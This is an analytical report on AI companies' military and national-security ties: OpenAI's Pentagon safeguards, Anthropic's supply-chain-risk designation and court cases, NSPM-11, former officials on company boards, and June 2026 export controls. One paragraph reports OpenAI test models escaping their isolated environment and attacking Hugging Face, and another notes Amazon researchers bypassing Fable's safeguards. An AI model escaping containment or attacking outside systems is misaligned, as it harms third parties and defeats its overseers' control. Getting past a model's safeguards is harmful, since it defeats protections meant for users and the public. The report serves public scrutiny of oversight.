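OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack and that its set-up will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. In a typical design, a classifier scores how closely a prompt or an answer resembles a forbidden use. The system can then block the request or flag it for a person to review. Of OpenAI's four safeguards, this is the only one that could stop an individual request as it happens.

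A request often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether it is forbidden. Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which phones visited the same two addresses. The request may look the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people in Ohio. A request to rank targets doesn't show whether an officer will check the ranking before anyone fires. OpenAI could block everything suspicious, but a customer who bought the model for intelligence analysis would not accept that for long.

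The disputed request for models with "minimal refusal rates" is some evidence of pressure in that direction. OpenAI says the document containing the request is a draft. The Justice Department's lawyer first told The Intercept that it was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not final. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The version of 27 February keeps the heading of the section where the phrase appeared, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. OpenAI may well be right about the final wording, but its account would still mean that the Pentagon proposed a model that rarely refuses, weeks before OpenAI told the public that its safeguards would hold.

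The word "independently" also seems too strong, because the classifiers and their records are on a government network, where the government decides who gets an account and which files come in or go out. OpenAI has not published how many requests its classifiers have flagged or blocked there, or whether its staff have reviewed any.

### Cleared staff "in the loop"

A human "in the loop" usually means a person who must approve something before it happens. OpenAI doesn't say that its employees approve military requests, and it seems unlikely to have enough cleared employees to do so. Cleared employees more likely help users, review a sample of flagged requests and adjust the system. The number of cleared employees and the records they can open are not public.

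An engineer who sits with a unit might notice things that no classifier could, because she hears what a task is for. But need-to-know rules limit her to her own project, and even there she depends on what users choose to show her. If something troubles her, she can decline to help, and a safety researcher can propose a stricter classifier, but nothing in the public record shows that either has the authority to halt an operation.

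She also has few options for reporting a problem. She can tell colleagues who have the right clearance and a need to know, and the officials who manage the contract. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code protects defence contractors' employees from reprisal if they report a contract-related violation of law to certain people, including an inspector general, a member of Congress or a company manager responsible for handling misconduct. But it doesn't give her a right to disclose classified information to people who may not receive it, such as a journalist, an outside researcher or an uncleared colleague on OpenAI's safety team.

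These channels also work better for reporting violations of law than violations of a company's promises. If Pentagon lawyers consider a use legal but the engineer thinks OpenAI's contract forbids it, an inspector general may see only a contract dispute. OpenAI's executives would have to decide what to do, but an executive without access to the relevant compartment could learn only that there was a problem, not what it was. OpenAI's account of the agreement does not explain who in the company could hear the details.

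### The contract terms

The contract language OpenAI published begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It then sets limits, most of which refer to existing law or policy.

The Pentagon may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently, but this restriction applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is not the same as requiring a person to approve every shot.

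OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change could not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date, January 2023, in a sentence about testing weapons, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. This could soon matter because in June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

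The first published version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to the Pentagon for stronger wording, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). Under the new clause, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. Axios' sources said nobody had formally signed the clause yet. The amendment that The Intercept obtained predates the new wording, so it can't show whether anyone signed it later. An OpenAI spokesman said in September that the signed agreement contains the company's three limits.

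*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) identifies several ways around the new wording. The most serious relies on the word "intentionally". US Special Operations Command once bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to watch any of them.

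Laperruque also points out that the government has long treated "surveillance" as collecting data, not searching data it already holds. On that reading, an analyst could ask a model to search purchased records for Americans without conducting surveillance. The new clause counts against this reading because it mentions the "use" of commercial data, but only as a form of tracking, surveillance or monitoring. The executive branch has never published its legal reasons for thinking such purchases are constitutional, so OpenAI has tied some of its limits to interpretations of the law that it may not be able to read.

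Laperruque considers the exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies a meaningful restriction but asks what happens in a joint task force, or if an intelligence agency gets another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't contradict the announcement. But one officer has traditionally led both Cyber Command and the NSA, so the distinction is slight.

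OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, though it doesn't expect to need to. It would first have to find out about the violation, then give up the whole contract over one misuse. The Pentagon has also recently shown, in Anthropic's case, how it treats a supplier that resists. Ordinary federal contracts usually require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, but it is not public whether OpenAI's prototype agreement does.

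Even less is known about the other suppliers. In July, two months after the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had provided "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar quoted in George Washington University's *The Pentagon's AI Contracts* (2026), calls the broader pattern "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits questions like surveillance and autonomous weapons.

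### Why did Anthropic refuse "all lawful purposes"?

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two of the same uses while negotiating to extend Anthropic's 2025 agreement to classified networks. Anthropic insisted that the contract ban mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted the model for all lawful purposes.

Laperruque asks why the Pentagon then accepted from OpenAI what it had just rejected from Anthropic. The reason is probably that the restrictions were different. Anthropic's bans would have applied even to uses that government lawyers considered legal, whereas OpenAI's published terms mostly follow what the law already requires. OpenAI says its contract offers better guarantees than Anthropic's original one. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms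 to every company.

The government did much more than end the negotiations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later gave the court a much narrower description of one of the designations. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports them saying that it would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a military system.

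The government's constitutional argument is that elected leaders and the commanders under them answer for how the military uses force, while a company that can veto a lawful use answers only to its owners. The practical argument is that troops can't rely on a tool that its supplier might change or withdraw. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

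In court, the government also argued that AI models are opaque and change quickly, and that its trust in Anthropic had broken down, according to MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*. A buyer does have to trust the maker to some extent, because training can give a model behaviour that the buyer won't find by inspecting it. But OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models are also opaque and change quickly, so only the loss of trust is specific to Anthropic, and that came out of an argument about contract terms.

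Anthropic replied that it had no way to see, control or switch off a model the Pentagon had already deployed. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the appeal hearing in May, the company's lawyer said the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs. He said the designation was typically reserved for companies from countries the United States regards as adversaries. Anthropic argues that the government is punishing it for disagreeing and could do the same to any contractor whose views it dislikes.

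If Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, as it said in its defence, then it could not have enforced its two bans either. It would have had to rely on the government's word, or on someone inside coming forward.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, Section 3252 of Title 10 and Section 4713 of Title 41, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company challenged the Section 3252 designation in a federal court in California and the Section 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC.

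Anthropic did better in California, where the judge provisionally blocked the Section 3252 designation in March. In late August she ruled against the government, writing of its evidence that "the record is slim". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the court found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

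In April, three judges in Washington declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered it, The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September, the court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

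Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations. The laws' wording may partly explain why the rulings differ. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as something an "adversary" might do, while Section 4713 refers to "any person", which makes it much easier to apply to an American company.

The majority's reasoning poses a problem for any company that wants to check how its model is used. Every developer influences its models by training them. OpenAI says it also runs and updates filters on the Pentagon's classified cloud, which would give it more influence. If influence is the danger, OpenAI seems to be the greater danger, yet the government has not designated it. The government seems to tolerate a supplier's influence as long as it trusts the supplier.

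### NSPM-11 and the ban on kill switches

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, made supplier control a matter of general policy when President Trump signed it on 5 June. It directs agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on.

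The order to end contracts applies, as far as the law allows, to companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. One refusal to sign a contract would not obviously meet that test. The order also covers subcontractors, which matters for arrangements like Anthropic's with Palantir. The memorandum offers companies that cooperate help with security, including vetting personnel.

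NSPM-11 requires the government's approval for much of what a company might want to do with a safety stack, though it does not forbid having one. A filter that blocks an officer's request arguably prevents use of the system, and a stricter filter installed later arguably modifies it. OpenAI could still run filters that the Pentagon had approved in advance, but it would struggle to keep the "full discretion" it claimed in February. Whether OpenAI and the Pentagon have since changed their agreement is not public.

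The memorandum requires monitoring but assigns it to the government. It defines controllability as the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action", and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It also calls for standard testing methods for national security AI and for a classified annex, so outsiders will not see all the rules.

Two former officials assessed the policy for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides which uses are lawful, and he wants Congress to set the limits. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds the emphasis on human accountability sensible and largely continuous with President Biden's policy, but doubts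 that people will trust this White House to carry it out. He also asks what the United States gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies. A harsher assessment from the privacy group EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

### The Minab school strike

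On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American airstrike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command used Claude in the bombardment for work including "target identification".

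Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and added that a human makes the final decision. A cleared Anthropic employee who had worked on Maven might have known something even if Amodei did not, but could have told him only if Amodei had the right clearance and a need to know.

OpenAI's safeguards would probably not have caught the strike either. Officers who approve a mistaken target from a list break none of OpenAI's three limits, because the surveillance is not domestic, the weapon is not autonomous and a person makes the decision. A classifier would have had nothing to flag, because a school that an old database lists as a military site looks like any other target. Someone would have to compare the model's answer with the underlying intelligence, the officer's decision and what the missile hit to find the error, and the government holds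 all those records.

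## What do former intelligence and defence officials do on company boards?

An executive without the right clearance may never learn how the military uses the company's model. Companies can partly remedy this by giving senior positions to people who have spent their careers around classified information, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. How much these people can do depends on their position.

| Position | Power | Examples |
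|---|---|---|
| Director | Votes on the company's major decisions | Paul Nakasone, former head of the NSA, at OpenAI |
| Trustee | Helps choose directors but has no vote on the board | Richard Fontaine, former National Security Council official, at Anthropic |
| Adviser | Gives advice that the company may ignore | David Cohen, former deputy director of the CIA, at Anthropic; Dan Driscoll, former Army Secretary, at OpenAI |
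| Reserve officer | Advises the Army part-time while working in industry | Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer |

### Paul Nakasone at OpenAI

Nakasone, a retired general who ran the NSA and was the longest-serving head of Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board on 13 June 2024. OpenAI (2024) said his first priority would be the Safety and Security Committee, which the board had set up two weeks earlier. At the time, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive.

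The committee has since gained power. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace its directors at any time. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Nakasone on both boards. The committee belongs to the Foundation but oversees safety and security across the whole company, and it can require fixes or delays before a model is released, according to Inside Philanthropy.

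Paul Christiano, who still works for the government, joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. He is a director of the OpenAI Foundation but only a non-voting observer on the Group's board. The Foundation says he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters in his government job, and from all model evaluations. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also prevents the government from using him for the work he knows best.

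### Anthropic's trustees and advisers

Anthropic has no equivalent of Nakasone on its board. Its security experts sit on an advisory council and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

The trust has room for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors in consultation with the company. From the start, Anthropic wanted the trustees to cover national security, among other fields. Fontaine, who joined in 2025, runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He has worked at the State Department, in Congress and at the National Security Council, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's leaders.

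Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined Anthropic's trust in October 2026. He belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government on defence and technology (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The other trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move from overseeing the company to working for its management makes the trust look less independent than its rules suggest.

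None of the directors the trust has chosen comes from the military or an intelligence agency. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, but it lost its majority when one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

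Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. It is unclear whether putting a model on a classified network would count, and the agreement that governs the trust isn't public.

The National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, which Anthropic created in August 2025, has more former officials and less power. Its eleven founding members, listed in Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, included:

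- Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, former senators. Blunt served on the intelligence committee, and Tester chaired the subcommittee that oversees defence spending.
- David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.
- Patrick Shanahan, a former acting Secretary of Defense.
- Dave Luber, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA.
- Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, who ran the agency responsible for the nuclear weapons laboratories under Presidents Trump and Biden respectively.

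The council helps Anthropic find uses for its models in areas such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, build partnerships with government, and develop standards for responsible use. Fontaine was also a founding member, so he helped the company expand its government work while choosing directors who are supposed to balance that business against the public interest.

### Other companies and the Army Reserve

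When Anthropic announced its council, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced one like it, according to New India Abroad. Dina Powell McCormick, a former deputy national security adviser, served briefly on Meta's board in 2025, and Meta made her its president in January 2026. It is not clear from public evidence whether Microsoft or xAI has a comparable council.

One of Meta's executives, Bosworth, is also an Army officer. In June 2025, the Army created Detachment 201, a reserve unit of senior technology executives who serve part-time as advisers. Its first four members became lieutenant colonels. They were Bosworth, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, OpenAI's then chief product officer Kevin Weil, and OpenAI's former head of research Bob McGrew. Three more joined in June 2026, none of them from a frontier company. The Navy plans to do something similar, according to Task & Purpose's *Army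 commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said the first group helped send software developers to operational units, find weak points in munitions supply chains and adapt self-driving car technology for drones and boats. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) also describes an earlier Military.com report based on nearly two dozen unnamed sources. Some officials were enthusiastic about the unit, but the sources also worried that its officers had a financial stake in companies that sell to the military.

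The Army replied that the officers must recuse themselves from anything that affects their financial interests, and that the law bars them from selecting vendors. They file confidential financial disclosures, and lawyers review each task. Miller said Sankar could not deal with any AI programme in his reserve role and had worked on managing talent instead.

These rules address the most direct conflict, an officer steering a contract to his own employer, but they do less about advice on strategy. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first group with influencing "foundational strategies for autonomous systems". A strategy can shape what the Army buys for years. If it calls for the kind of product an executive's company makes, the company can benefit even if he has no part in choosing the vendor. The financial disclosures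 are confidential, so outsiders can't check how well the recusals work.

### What can they bring?

The best argument for these appointments is that AI companies are targets for foreign spies, and few people in the software industry have defended against a hostile government. OpenAI gave this as its main reason for choosing Nakasone, citing the need to protect its supercomputers, model weights and customers' data. A former NSA director should know how a foreign service would try to steal weights, and which defences would only slow it down. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also hired from US intelligence and law enforcement for their security teams. A director, however, can make the whole board take security seriously when it conflicts with moving quickly.

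Former officials also know how agencies work and whom to contact in them, which helps a company that wants to warn the government about a dangerous capability or find out why an agency has delayed an approval. The same contacts can help the company sell to the government, which is one reason critics distrust these appointments.

A director with a current clearance may also be able to receive classified briefings on threats to the company, but having once run an intelligence agency isn't enough to qualify for them. OpenAI's announcement of Nakasone's appointment did not mention a clearance, and it isn't public whether he has received classified briefings as a director.

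### A director who can't explain his vote

Suppose an intelligence agency tells a company's only director with a security clearance that a foreign government has recruited someone with access to the model weights. He urges the board to halve the number of people with access, which would slow research. When the other directors ask why, he is not allowed to tell them, so they have to either trust him or vote without knowing the reason for the measure.

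He could ask the agency for an unclassified version of the warning, but that version might leave out the details that make the warning convincing. Getting security clearances for more directors would probably take months, and the board may already have formally excluded some of them from classified information.

The problem is worse if the secret concerns the customer. A director might learn in a classified briefing that the Pentagon was using a model in a way the company had publicly promised to prevent. He could vote against renewing the contract, but he couldn't tell uncleared colleagues why, even though the board needed to judge the Pentagon's conduct.

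There is no public evidence that either situation has arisen at a frontier company. But if one had, the public would be very unlikely to hear about it because of the secrecy rules.

### Surveillance and the revolving door

Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about the NSA's surveillance programmes in 2013, reacted to Nakasone's appointment by telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products. According to Roytburg (2024), he wrote that there was "only one reason" to put an NSA director on a board. He feared that a company with access to millions of private conversations had brought in someone who used to run mass surveillance.

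Snowden's conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Directors don't ordinarily read customers' conversations, and the government can already use court orders and other legal demands to get data from American companies. OpenAI's technology had also reached US intelligence agencies through Microsoft before Nakasone joined the board. It is harder to dismiss the narrower worry that a director who spent years defending the NSA's methods may see less wrong with them than the company's users do. A board influences how hard a company fights a broad demand for data and which government contracts it accepts.

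OpenAI justified appointing Nakasone on cybersecurity grounds, including how AI could help hospitals, schools and banks defend themselves. That is a good reason to want him, but it doesn't show how he would vote on surveillance.

The revolving door, the movement of people between government and the companies it buys from or regulates, raises a different concern. An official who hopes for a job at a supplier may treat it leniently, and once he works there, his former colleagues may be more receptive to it. Driscoll, the clearest recent case, was Army Secretary when OpenAI reached its classified agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, and he swore in the second group of technology executives in June. He left in September after months of tension with Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, and OpenAI announced his new job on 2 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary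 Dan Driscoll for security role*).

Nothing public suggests that Driscoll did OpenAI any favours while in office. OpenAI says he will advise on how AI can strengthen national security, with a focus on US allies, and help its staff understand what security institutions need. Federal law temporarily restricts lobbying by former senior officials, but it doesn't generally bar them from working for a supplier.

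Anthropic's council has drawn similar suspicion. *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, published by Tom's Hardware, described it as an apparent way for the company to secure its place in a wealthy market. Some members also had other roles that could conflict with their work on the council. Shanahan sat on the board of Leidos, a large defence contractor. Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, both former advisers to congressional leaders, served on a commission that advises Congress on China, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the United States treats Chinese competitors. Anthropic emphasized that the council was bipartisan and said it would promote a "race to the top" on responsible uses.

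### Has any appointment changed a decision?

The best evidence concerns OpenAI's committee as a whole, not Nakasone. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed this but pointed out that the dates and reasons are unknown. Nakasone's part in the requests is also unknown.

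The group also wants to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A former head of the NSA would have been unusually well qualified to judge the contract's surveillance clauses, so the answer would make the purpose of his appointment much clearer.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its worst known security failure. Models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, although its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in late June and advised that there was no need to stop it. The failure was within Nakasone's expertise, but it doesn't show what he does on the board, because it isn't public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private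 Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

The evidence on the Army's reservists comes from the Army itself, which says they influenced several projects but gives no details of what those projects would have looked like without them.

Anthropic's well-connected advisers did not stop the Pentagon from designating the company a supply-chain risk. The designation came six months after Anthropic recruited two former senators, a former acting defence secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA to its advisory council. During the dispute, Anthropic said it strongly preferred to keep serving the military with its two safeguards in place. The council may have softened the dispute in private or helped preserve the NSA's access to Mythos, but there is no public evidence of either. It is also not known whether its members urged Anthropic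 to compromise or to hold firm.

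## Who is shut out when access depends on nationality or clearance?

The former officials on these boards and councils had careers that depended on security clearances, but many of the researchers who train the models can't get a clearance because they aren't US citizens. The rule that applies to the work determines how many people this affects and what it keeps them from doing.

The citizenship rule for clearances applies only to classified information. Export law restricts the release of certain technology, classified or not, to foreign persons, who are broadly people other than US citizens, permanent residents, and protected refugees or asylees. A company can do its own vetting for access to whatever it wants to protect, and can consider how people behave as well as where they come from.

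The same researcher can therefore be acceptable under one rule and not under another:

| Researcher working in California | Security clearance | Export law |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized US citizen born in China | Eligible, but has to explain foreign ties | Not a foreign person |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Not eligible | Not a foreign person |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Not eligible | Foreign person; needs a licence for controlled technology |
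| British citizen on a work visa | Not eligible | Foreign person; exceptions cover some controlled technology |

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of planting a recording device in a conference room (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). He is a Saudi national who had lived in the United States for more than a decade and held a green card (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*). He could not have got a clearance, but export law would have treated him like an American, so only OpenAI's own vetting and access controls limited his access to unclassified work. The accusation is unproven. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes the Washington Post as saying that prosecutors had not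 charged him with foreign espionage and that the government had not said whether he acted alone.

### Deemed exports

Showing a foreign colleague a file in a San Francisco office can legally be an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology that also has military uses. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" under these regulations to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, the export is to Canada.

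A company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign researcher only if it would need one to send the same technology to the researcher's country. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have put export controls on the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, so foreign researchers can ordinarily work with a frontier model's weights without a licence.

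Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Suppose a French researcher on a work visa tests whether an unreleased model can help someone make a chemical weapon, and the model gives a correct and detailed answer. The company may have just exported controlled information to France, and it could not have known before she asked that this would happen.

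Some answers may instead fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's stricter rules for military technology. The department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals under these rules. Because a company can't always predict which rules an answer will fall under, Just Security suggests keeping some employees out of work designed to produce weapons-related answers, such as certain biological and chemical evaluations. Those employees could still use the model for other things.

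### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have dealt with deemed exports for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

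At a chip maker, such a plan might keep controlled designs in a folder open only to people whose status the company has checked, and record who opens each file. These controls are less effective for an AI model because it can produce controlled information that was never in any file. Just Security therefore recommends that AI companies log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

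If a foreign employee's job requires controlled technology, the company applies for a licence for that employee. The application includes a résumé, which officials examine for signs that the technology might end up with someone else. Officials can make approval conditional on safeguards from the control plan. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until the licence is approved. Licence exceptions exempt nationals of partner countries from some of these requirements, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

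A good plan limits these burdens to a few jobs, because most employees never need controlled information. But this only works when using the model does not itself require a licence, and for 18 days in June 2026 a licence was required.

### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Administration officials had already considered barring foreign employees of US AI companies from frontier models. According to Just Security, The Information reported that industry opposition had kept the idea out of a 2 June executive order.

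At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence to export either model to any country or to any foreign person "wherever located", and expressly included deemed exports. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

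Lutnick said the reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but applying one to every foreign person in the world was new.

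Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the government's order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Some of them had presumably helped build the models they could no longer use. Similarly, a 1987 secrecy order briefly covered Israeli cryptographers' own results. Anthropic has not published how many employees lost access or whether its American staff kept using the models internally.

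*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, blames the deemed-export clause for the worldwide shutdown. It argues that the clause made compliance "completely impossible", since a company can't use location to block a foreign-born engineer in its San Francisco office. The argument holds for customers, who sign up with little more than an email address, but not for employees, whose immigration status American employers already have to record. Many foreign-born engineers are also citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

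On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same capability and whether other developers would receive similar letters. On 23 June Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

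A second letter, on 26 June, let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On the letter's wording, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the version made safe enough for the public.

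On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports. It had also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, quicker warnings about serious jailbreaks and staff to work alongside official testers.

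None of these remedies concerned Anthropic's foreign employees. Nobody accused the company of failing to vet them, and neither the public letters nor its own account mentions a leak. A Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal says the order coincided with growing concern in Washington about insider threats, which may have played a part. But the order may equally have covered these employees simply because it used the broadest available definition of an export.

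### Is using a model an export?

The dispute ended through negotiation, so it didn't settle whether Commerce had the power to do this. BIS told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that those opinions are still on the bureau's website. The House passed a bill in January to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

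Commerce could answer that a model reveals more than ordinary software does. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review doubts that the possibility of such laborious copying makes access a release under the deemed-export rule. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

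These objections protect customers much better than employees, because some employees directly handle the model weights, which customers never receive. Both Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein consider weights the clearest example of controllable technology. An order limited to weights would be easier to defend in court and would affect hardly anyone except the company's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that it could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and make it much harder to recruit from abroad.

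Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If it collects this data, it could obey a future order by cutting off only foreigners. Americans would then have less reason to complain, and the government would be under less pressure to back down.

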